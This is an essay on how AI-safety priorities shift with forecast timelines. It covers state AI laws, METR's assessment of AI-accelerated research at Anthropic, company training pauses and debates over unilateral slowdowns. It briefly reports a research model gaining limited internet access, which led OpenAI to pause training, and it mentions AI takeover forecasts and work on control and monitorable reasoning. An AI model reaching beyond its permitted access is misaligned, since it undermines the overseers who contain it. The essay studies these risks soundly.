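| Governance | Jurkovic: persuade companies to slow down or pause, seek a California law or executive order, lobby in Washington after a major incident | Illinois: annual independent audits. *Pacing the Frontier*: tools for an international slowdown | Ord: organisations, movements, careers in government |
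| Monitoring | Jurkovic: assess AI progress, research automation and computing power from inside companies, and investigate incidents | Anthropic: regular public measurements, with outside evaluators to check them | Nearest item on Ord's list: found an organisation, in this case one that can keep a consistent record |

Alignment and governance priorities change almost completely across the horizons. Monitoring priorities change much less, because the same measurements stay useful and mainly need to continue for longer.

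### Alignment

Jurkovic would put most technical effort into measuring AI progress and documenting risks, but wants some people to keep working on alignment and control in case superintelligence comes soon, focusing on the first AI systems that automate research. That focus makes sense because people would depend on those systems for much of the later safety work. Jurkovic also wants companies to give safety a larger share of their computing power and to accept some loss of capability where necessary, for example to keep a model's written reasoning easy to monitor. Neither step requires a discovery, so a company's leaders could take both within weeks.

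Google DeepMind's paper also favors an "anytime" approach, meaning one that developers could put into practice at short notice whenever it became necessary. Shah and colleagues were very uncertain about dates but thought that powerful AI might plausibly exist by 2030, so they concentrated on measures that fit easily into the existing process for building models.

This approach is a good way to handle an uncertain deadline, but its advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, because a safety measure that suits the methods of 2026 may not suit those of 2036. For instance, keeping written reasoning readable will achieve nothing if future models stop reasoning in words. Foundational research is slower but depends less on how today's models work, so it fits best in the last column.

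The right alignment work also depends on what governance achieves. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) contrasts two plans. In the first, governments would agree on a global pause, perhaps for decades, and researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on ways to make people more intelligent. In the second, without such an agreement, companies that take alignment seriously would stop together just short of superintelligence. They would pause for as long as their lead over the nearest reckless competitor lasted, and use the time for alignment research with the help of very advanced AI.

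Alexander's examples of such a lead are two months and six months. That is too short to train a new generation of theorists and barely long enough for a company to recruit a team, so the company would have to rely on the researchers it already employed and the problems they had already written down. Someone who expects the second plan should therefore want strong alignment teams inside the leading companies now, while someone who expects a long pause has more reason to invest in universities.

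### How long a law takes

Laws, like research, take time to produce results, although governance can look faster because a legislature does not need a scientific breakthrough to restrict AI. After a state legislature passes a bill, there is usually a wait for the governor to sign it and then a period for companies to prepare. An independent auditor may have nothing to examine until a company has been following the law for some months. The three state laws on frontier AI illustrate these delays.

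| Law | Signed | In force | First compulsory independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 2028 |

California's law took effect three months after it was signed, but almost two years after the same state senator first introduced a broader bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed that bill in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a year and a half before its entry into force. According to a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, the act's requirements for the largest developers will include publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours. California already requires similar frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days.

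Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will start at least 17 months after the governor's signature. If the median arrival date for superintelligence is 15 months after Jurkovic's post and the risk of arrival is constant over time, there is a 53% chance that superintelligence will not have arrived when the audit requirement begins, and a 31% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2028, when the first year of audits would be complete. Under Ord's forecast for transformative AI, the corresponding chances are about 96% and 93%. It is therefore sensible to include the audits in a five-year plan, but they are too uncertain to rely on in a one-year plan.

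### What can still take effect within a year

Jurkovic recommends three kinds of work for people without technical skills, and increasingly for technical people too. The first is persuading AI companies to slow down sharply or pause without waiting for governments, though this depends on the companies agreeing. The second is lobbying California for a law or an executive order that would have the same effect within 6 to 12 months. The third is lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, which Jurkovic considers worthwhile only if the next six months bring an AI incident about ten times as severe as a recent one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

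*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a study commissioned by California Governor Gavin Newsom called for new state powers to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, and to order emergency shutdowns. The study was released on 18 November, soon after Jurkovic's post. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

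Senator Josh Becker introduced one of the resulting bills, SB 27, on 8 December. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes its timetable. From 1 April 2027, the largest developers would have to limit the share of their computing power that they spend on frontier AI research, and wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. The state's Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits from July 2027. But independent verification of the companies' reports on computing power would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and until then the regulator could not audit those reports itself.

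Even the April date is ambitious, because under California's constitution an ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house approve it as an urgent measure. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the waiting period blank. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors and support it, worry that it may do too little too late. Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027, a month after the limits would begin, and the rest of the group's medians are later that year. With the 15-month median for superintelligence used above, the limits have about an 81% chance of starting in time, and verification has about a 35% chance.

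Hashim and colleagues call the prospects for federal legislation within a few months grim, but far from hopeless. In November members of Congress presented a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act, and more of them were calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Hashim and colleagues quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people who have given up on legislation and treaties underestimate how fast Congress can act. The forecaster Nate Silver thinks one major AI disruption to banking or aviation might change political opinion very quickly.

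If Silver is right, some of the most useful federal work is preparing for an incident. Advocates cannot choose when one happens, but they can draft a bill, inform sponsors and answer likely objections beforehand. That would save months when speed matters most. This work would also be useful if the incident came in 2030, provided somebody kept the draft up to date.

Earlier laws can shorten the delay for later ones in the same way. SB 53 assigned the Office of Emergency Services to receive reports of AI incidents, and SB 27 would give that office new powers instead of creating a new regulator. Governance is therefore cumulative in practice, since a reporting law that may have seemed weak in 2025 left an office that a stronger law could use in 2027.

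### Governance after the first year

With about five years available, advocates can wait for political conditions to improve. Delaney says that someone who considers the Trump administration unusually unlikely to regulate AI may achieve more by working on longer timelines. A president who takes office in January 2029 could sign a law that year, and audits might begin in 2031. Delaney adds that some international agreements may also need many steps in sequence. *Pacing the Frontier* calls on the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools for such an agreement, which it says the world lacks. If countries won't negotiate limits on AI chips until they trust a method of counting each other's chips, starting negotiations sooner saves little time unless the method is ready.

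Public opinion could also change a great deal over more than ten years. Ord suggests that by 2035 AI could have caused double-digit unemployment and strong public feeling about it. He therefore wants people to be more open to policies that could not pass today and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently holds power. On long timelines, he also advises spending less time on daily AI news, which is reasonable for a civil servant who hopes to run a department in 2036 but would badly serve someone lobbying in Sacramento this winter. Ord's list also includes working up through a government, founding an organisation and training students, because people in senior positions can use opportunities that nobody can foresee in detail.

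### Why monitoring is both urgent and cumulative

People deciding what to do next year need the latest measurement quickly, but it means little without earlier ones to compare it with. The best-known series of such measurements is METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them on the tasks. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took them about eight hours. GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds, and GPT-5's was about three hours.

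Repeated measurements of time horizons show changes of pace that a single test could not. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. That is 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year, so progress in 2025 was roughly 50% faster than the long-run trend.

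By March 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take people longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, METR could no longer locate the model's limit precisely. The human completion times for the longest tasks were also more often estimated than measured.

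The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At the 2025 rate, that is 16 months of progress, so a reader could not tell from this figure alone whether a model was on trend or more than a year ahead of trend.

A longer record helps because the same error is spread over more years. Suppose two measurements are both as imprecise as this one, with independent errors. If they are a year apart, the estimated growth rate could be wrong by about 2.6 doublings a year in either direction, which makes it useless. If they are six years apart, it could be wrong by only about 0.4, which is precise enough to distinguish a doubling time of 210 days from one of 135. But a six-year average hides a change that began last spring, so monitors need frequent measurements as well as a long series. They also need tasks that both old and new models have attempted.

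A test that no longer measures progress well is hard to replace. The AI Futures Project's April update brought its forecasts forward partly because METR had issued a new version of its task set, which showed a faster trend than the old one. Some of the change in the forecast therefore came from the change of test. In April the group still considered METR's time-horizon series the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought that relying on it alone had huge weaknesses, because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other indicators, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up their software engineers. Both are sensible additions, but each has a shorter record.

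Cotra, who now works at METR, suspects that the idea of a time horizon may stop making sense for very long tasks. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project for one person often has parts that a team can do at the same time. If so, AI agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on software projects of any size. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large human team would need, which would show how much of the work must be done in sequence. That also matters for judging how much AI could speed up alignment theory. Cotra's example of a task that might truly take a year is a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture.

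The same article shows how quickly a good forecast can go out of date. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When public tests saturate, monitors can look inside the companies. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

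METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

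When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent rate of progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would weaken the case for very short timelines.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, although factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

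Outsiders cannot check much of this, which is its main weakness. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the full evidence was ambiguous, and METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about the vague problems that make up a large part of real research.

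The assessment improved on what the public already had. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document Anthropic was less sure and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Given the uncertainty, this could not be distinguished from 2, and a reader of the public version could not have known how close to that figure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

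This work built on several earlier rounds. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked for better surveys and for indicators that would give earlier warning. Between March and June, METR also gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An organisation founded in August 2026 would have lacked this experience and known less about what to ask for.

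### What Anthropic proposes to publish

Anthropic proposes three public measurements: how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well it can oversee and stop its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It published the first figures in September. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, who would check safety practices, report incidents and track the key figures.

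The measurements would have been more useful if companies had begun publishing them in 2023. Anthropic's first set shows a level but not a trend. If the company repeats the exercise every three months, it will have five sets by September 2027, when AI will be doing most AI research according to many of the November forecasts. Nobody can later reconstruct how staff used AI in a quarter that went unrecorded, so starting a slow, cumulative record can be one of the most urgent tasks.

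Shared definitions across companies matter as much as how often Anthropic publishes. If one company counts a research task as automated when AI wrote the code, and another does so only when AI chose the experiment, their figures will not be comparable. Outside evaluators may also see the evidence without being allowed to publish it, as METR's experience shows.

### Choosing a horizon from evidence

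Capability monitoring can help a field choose between short-horizon and long-horizon work. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive early or late. Short-horizon work is worth 1 if it arrives early and 0.2 if it arrives late, while long-horizon work is worth 0 if it arrives early and 1 if it arrives late. Without further evidence, the field does best by choosing short-horizon work, which has an average value of 0.6. If monitoring predicted the timing correctly 75% of the time, following its predictions would raise the average to about 0.78. At 60% accuracy, the average would be 0.64.

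In this example, the better evidence helps as much as a 29% increase in the whole field's effort. The example's numbers are invented, and a real field should prepare for both cases, but monitoring can take very little work compared with the size of the decisions that depend on it. METR's work at Anthropic, for instance, took about half a person-year.

Delaney's option-value argument for starting with short-horizon work assumes that later evidence will be strong enough to justify switching away from it, even if some uncertainty remains. Ord expects the uncertainty to last almost until transformative AI arrives, so it is unclear whether the evidence will ever be that strong.

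Suppose a researcher does short-horizon work until their median forecast for AGI is more than three years away. Whether they ever switch to long-horizon work depends on the shape of the forecast. If the chance of AGI arriving is constant over time and the median is 15 months away today, it will still be 15 months away after two years without AGI, so they never switch. On the long-tailed curve with the same median, each year without AGI adds a year to the median remaining wait. After 21 months, in about August 2028, that wait would pass three years. A ten-year research programme that began then would finish in 2038 instead of 2036.

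Someone with a constant-risk forecast therefore cannot decide when to switch to long-timeline priorities just from how much time has passed. They need a measured result that could lower their estimate of the risk, such as the benchmark index growing no faster over a year than it used to. If they cannot say in advance what result would persuade them, they will keep prioritizing for a short timeline indefinitely.

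### What a switching rule costs when forecasts reverse

Jurkovic's own forecasts provide a test of one such rule, which is to do short-horizon work whenever the median for AGI is three years away or less, and long-horizon work otherwise. Someone following it would have done short-horizon work in December 2024 and switched to long-horizon work when the February 2026 note in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* put the median almost four years away. They would have switched back by 17 November, when the median was again at about the end of 2027.

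Suppose it takes six months to find and learn long-horizon work and three months to return to the old work. Someone who followed the rule would have been ready to start the new work in August, worked on it for three months, and then spent until February 2027 returning to the old work. They would have lost nine months out of twelve to switching and have about ten months left before the median date. The three months of work might be useful to a successor, but few ten-year projects produce much that early.

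A simple formula shows when such a switch is worthwhile. If changing over costs c months and the new work is m times as valuable per month, switching beats staying only if the new plan remains the right one for longer than:

c × m / (m − 1) months

If c is six months, the new plan must last 18 months to break even when the new work is 1.5 times as valuable as the old, 12 months when it is twice as valuable, and nine months when it is three times as valuable. The February forecast lasted nine months, so the new work would have had to be three times as valuable to break even, or four times including the cost of returning.

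Two changes make the rule less wasteful. One is to leave a gap between the thresholds, for instance by switching to long-horizon work only when the median is more than five years away and switching back only when it is less than two. Jurkovic's forecasts would then have caused no switch. The other is to wait for a second piece of evidence before switching. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, which would have been a good reason not to act on the February forecast.

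Waiting is riskier when forecasts are getting shorter. If the median forecast for AGI is about 13 months away and the chance of arrival is the same each month, there is a 14% chance that AGI arrives during a three-month wait. If the median is almost four years away, the chance is 4%. It therefore makes sense to switch quickly towards short-horizon work and slowly away from it, which supports Delaney's view for people who can move easily.

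But reacting quickly is also risky, because sudden evidence may be weak. The November note in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gives METR's assessment of Anthropic as the main reason for the change. That assessment is the best available, but its estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old pace. If next year's data support the figure of 1.4, some people who left long projects in November will want to go back to them.

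A field can avoid much of this disruption by not moving the people who are hardest to move. Funders can direct new grants and recruits towards the horizon that currently looks neglected, and leave in place civil servants and theorists in the middle of long projects. If priorities later reverse, funders only have to redirect the next round of grants and recruits.

### Work that appears in every column

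Measuring how AI companies use their computing power is useful at every horizon. Jurkovic wants outside groups to do it now, as a technical foundation for a pause. Anthropic has proposed publishing the data. SB 27 would require the largest developers to report it, along with their models' capabilities and surveys of their staff. The kind of international agreement that the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories want would probably need this data too. In ten years, it would show how the division of computing power between research, products and safety had changed.

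Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27 would let each developer choose how to count its computing operations, so a company could pick the method that made its research look smallest. A fair, checkable method developed in the next six months would improve the bill, and would still be useful if the bill failed and Congress took up the subject in 2030.

In alignment, the closest equivalent is a clear list of unsolved problems, with tests that any answer must pass. A company with Alexander's two-month lead could give the list to AI researchers immediately, and a doctoral student could start with it in 2030. Training is also useful at every horizon if it is short enough. Someone who learns this winter how to assess AI systems inside a company could be doing that work by summer and leading a team in 2036.

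These projects come close to passing Mowshowitz's test, because they are useful whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. But none of them makes AI safer unless somebody acts on the results. A finding that AI research has doubled in speed will do little good in 2027 unless a company or a regulator has already decided how to respond to it.

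## Slowing AI development to give research more time

If measurements show that AI research is accelerating, companies and governments can slow it down. A single researcher has to take AGI's arrival date as given, but society partly controls it, because companies choose when to train new models and governments can restrict that training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level.

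If a line of research needs five more years of work, with each step depending on the last, and AGI may arrive in two, adding researchers won't finish it in time. Delaying AGI would give more time to that research and to every other unfinished project. The most useful short-term work might then be persuading people to slow AI development.

The value of campaigning for a slowdown depends partly on how much research is under way. In a field with 100 projects that each need two more years, about 33 should finish before superintelligence arrives, if the risk of its arrival is constant and the median arrival time is 15 months away. If developers slowed down enough to move every possible arrival date back by a year, about 57 would finish. A campaign with a 10% chance of achieving this adds 2.4 finished projects on average, about as many as starting seven more projects would. In a field with only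 ten projects, the same campaign adds an average of 0.24, which is less than starting one more would add. These estimates also assume a delay of a full year, and the steps that companies took in 2026 produced a far shorter one.

### How much time the steps of 2026 bought

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

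A day later, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model gave a median estimate of two to three days for the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic postponed one training run, but its staff and their AI systems can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, and the January run can use whatever they find. Developers call this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives it as a reason not to make developers postpone training. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the delay. If that model would have made research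 6% faster, six weeks without it set research back by about two and a half days (42 × 0.06), close to the AI Futures Project's figure.

How much time the delay adds therefore depends on when the work must be finished. An engineer who must secure the weights before the next model exists gains all six weeks, while a theorist who must understand superintelligent agents before anyone builds one gains two or three days.

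Anthropic's reassignment of researchers may matter more than its training delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Such a move slows capabilities research that would continue during a training delay, and adds people to safety research.

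OpenAI paused more of its work for a shorter time. According to its November article *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training with no live internet access. Eleven days can be enough to make a change like that. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face breach had forced an earlier pause in OpenAI's model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

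A waiting rule that applies to every new model gives researchers more time than delaying a single training run. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how long such a wait would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the delay to the AI Futures Project's two milestones.

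| Step | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
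| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But delaying the use of one model also delays its successor, so the lags add up over several generations. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60–90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

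Even a 126-day delay provides only 7% of the time a five-year project needs. If the median time to superintelligence is 15 months and the risk of its arrival is constant over time, the delay raises the chance of finishing such a project first from 6% to 8%. The chance of finishing a one-year project rises much more, from 57% to 70%.

### How long a slowdown people want

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He wants companies to slow down without stopping, because he considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a halt would deprive people of AI's benefits and that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals, as they stand, would not provide the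 extra year or two.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about experimental research, but it doesn't apply to theory. A mathematician trying to define what it means for an agent to have a goal did not need a capable model in 2023 and could have used every extra month. If alignment involves 25-year stretches of serial work, as Soares describes, those lost years matter as much as any lost now.

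Paul Christiano wants more than Amodei does. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview with Patel, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Because this pause would end when those conditions are met rather than on a set date, it would in principle give slow research the time it needs. In practice, governments and companies would have to maintain the pause for as long as the research took, which would be difficult if it took 20 years.

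Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI systems helping safety researchers. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume only if those talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Of these proposals, only this one has a date that would leave time for a whole ten-year research programme.

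### Whether one company should stop alone

One dispute that autumn was over what safety-minded people should do if no such agreement is reached. In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticised a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which holds that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals continue, that its staff should quit even if they work on alignment, and that a country should restrict AI whatever other countries do. Alexander's first choice is a global pause. He objects that SURA has no plan for a race that continues anyway, and that it gives up his fallback, in which careful companies build up a lead and use it to work on alignment when they are just short of superintelligence.

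Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance of success therefore lies in the fallback. Mowshowitz calls this Alexander's strongest point, but doubts that ordinary versions of stopping and speaking out damage the fallback, and expects reasonable ones to help it a little.

A company can also pause on its own and resume training if others do not follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a company that halts its frontier training runs, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves the affected staff to alignment or product work. The company loses some of its lead but gains alignment researchers, so the pause could do some good even if nobody copies it. Irving admits that the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether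 others are following, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin objects to the fallback itself. He argues that to gain a lead, careful companies have to develop AI as fast as they can, which in practice is the same plan as that of people who simply want their own side to win. He prefers a rule that would still work well if everyone followed it, and racing because one trusts oneself is not such a rule. Alexander replied, as quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted some risk that the companies would fail to arrange one.

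This dispute matters for slow research because building a lead may reduce the time researchers have. Suppose a reckless company will reach superintelligence in 24 months, and a careful one reaches the brink of it in 18 months and stops. Researchers still have 24 months, with much better AI to help them for the last six. But if rivals learn from the careful company's progress how to go faster, and the reckless one needs only 20 months, researchers lose four months overall and have the better AI for only two. Alexander and his critics disagree about which case is closer to the truth. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks the case for SURA depends partly on whether racing uses up valuable time.

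### Rivals and verification

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals will continue. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety measures are expensive and only companies with a lead can afford them, so if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and all of them would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, a pause is less urgent, and slow research has more time than most people in this debate assume.

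The size of a company's lead limits how much it can delay the first dangerous system by pausing alone. If its nearest rival is three months behind and keeps going at the same speed, stopping for a year delays that system by about three months. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a US-only pause could gain about a year at most, unless it also slowed Chinese companies. That is enough for a one-year project but far too short for a programme that needs ten more years, which is why Lifland thinks very low risk probably requires an international agreement. A pause proposal summarised by Fudan University follows the same logic and would have well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, subject to effective verification.

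Verifying a slowdown is a separate problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of one-off decisions. When Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing AI, it said that the leading companies would need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

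Outside evaluation and waiting periods are partial answers. The outside evaluators Anthropic planned to bring in have begun work, and Amodei wants governments to require them at other companies too. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

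But the steps that outsiders can check most easily may delay AI development the least. A large pretraining run occupies many chips for weeks, so an evaluator can probably tell whether it has started. The research that continued during Anthropic's delay consists of many smaller experiments and ideas, and limiting it would require the detailed measurements of computing power that Jurkovic and SB 27's supporters want. A pause that covers only what is easy to see will often resemble Anthropic's, nominally lasting weeks but delaying development by only days.

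Some people worry instead that a pause would never end. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers this unlikely because people will not forget a technology they expect to be so useful. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

### Whether slowing AI takes people away from alignment

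Campaigning for a slowdown takes time away from research. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it exchanged private statements about this and revised them until both were ready to publish. They persuaded each other on many points. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek summary written by an AI, outlines the two positions.

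One view is that activism to slow AI is undervalued, because AI companies move faster than society does, and that some money should move to it. The example given is Ralph Nader, who made cars safer without working on car technology. The other view, apparently Herd's, is that broad arguments can't settle the matter and that people should compare particular projects, using simple models and their own estimates. On this view, the top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. That is also what a government would most need to know when deciding how long a pause should last.

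Some alignment work may also do harm by hiding evidence of misalignment, since a public that sees fewer alarming incidents has less reason to demand caution. But withholding this work until the last minute, in the hope that incidents will frighten people, is reckless. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) doubts that this would work. Halberstadt thinks that companies unable to align a model properly would not slow down, because so much money is at stake, and would instead use superficial fixes that appear to work and later fail disastrously.

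Quitting in protest creates a similar trade-off. If everyone who is worried leaves an AI company, only the optimists remain to make its decisions. One suggestion was that ideally fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff, and a larger share of their capabilities staff, would quit publicly. This would draw attention while leaving most of the alignment work intact.

Campaigning and research also draw on different people. Few lobbyists could do theoretical research instead, and theorists may be poor lobbyists. The two activities compete most for money, for senior people whom both researchers and politicians trust, and for young people who have not yet chosen a career.

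### Which research could use a year, and which would need ten

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) distinguishes three "security factors": the ability to build more capable AI safely, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold AI development back. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. Restraint gives safety research more time, but how useful that time is depends on what researchers can finish in it. The table shows the chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives if a slowdown delays every possible arrival date by the same amount. It assumes that, without a slowdown, the median arrival is 15 months away and the risk of arrival is constant over time.

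| Work remaining | No slowdown | 1-year slowdown | 2-year slowdown | 5-year slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 57% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 33% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 years | 6% | 11% | 19% | 100% |
| 10 years | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6% |

On Ord's forecast for transformative AI, a one-year slowdown raises the chance that a five-year project finishes in time from 80% to 85%, and that a ten-year project does from 57% to 61%. Any delay therefore helps a little, whatever the project. But a researcher with a 15-month median forecast who is working on a ten-year project gains almost nothing from one extra year and needs something like the 2040 proposal.

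An extra year would most help work that is already close to being useful. The chance that Illinois's audits begin before superintelligence would rise from 53% to 93%. Researchers could also use the year to test and improve tools they already have, such as natural language autoencoders. In 2025, Amodei hoped for a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. A two-year slowdown would raise the chance of finishing that work in time from 16% to about 49% if it takes until 2030, but only from 1% to 3% if it takes until 2035.

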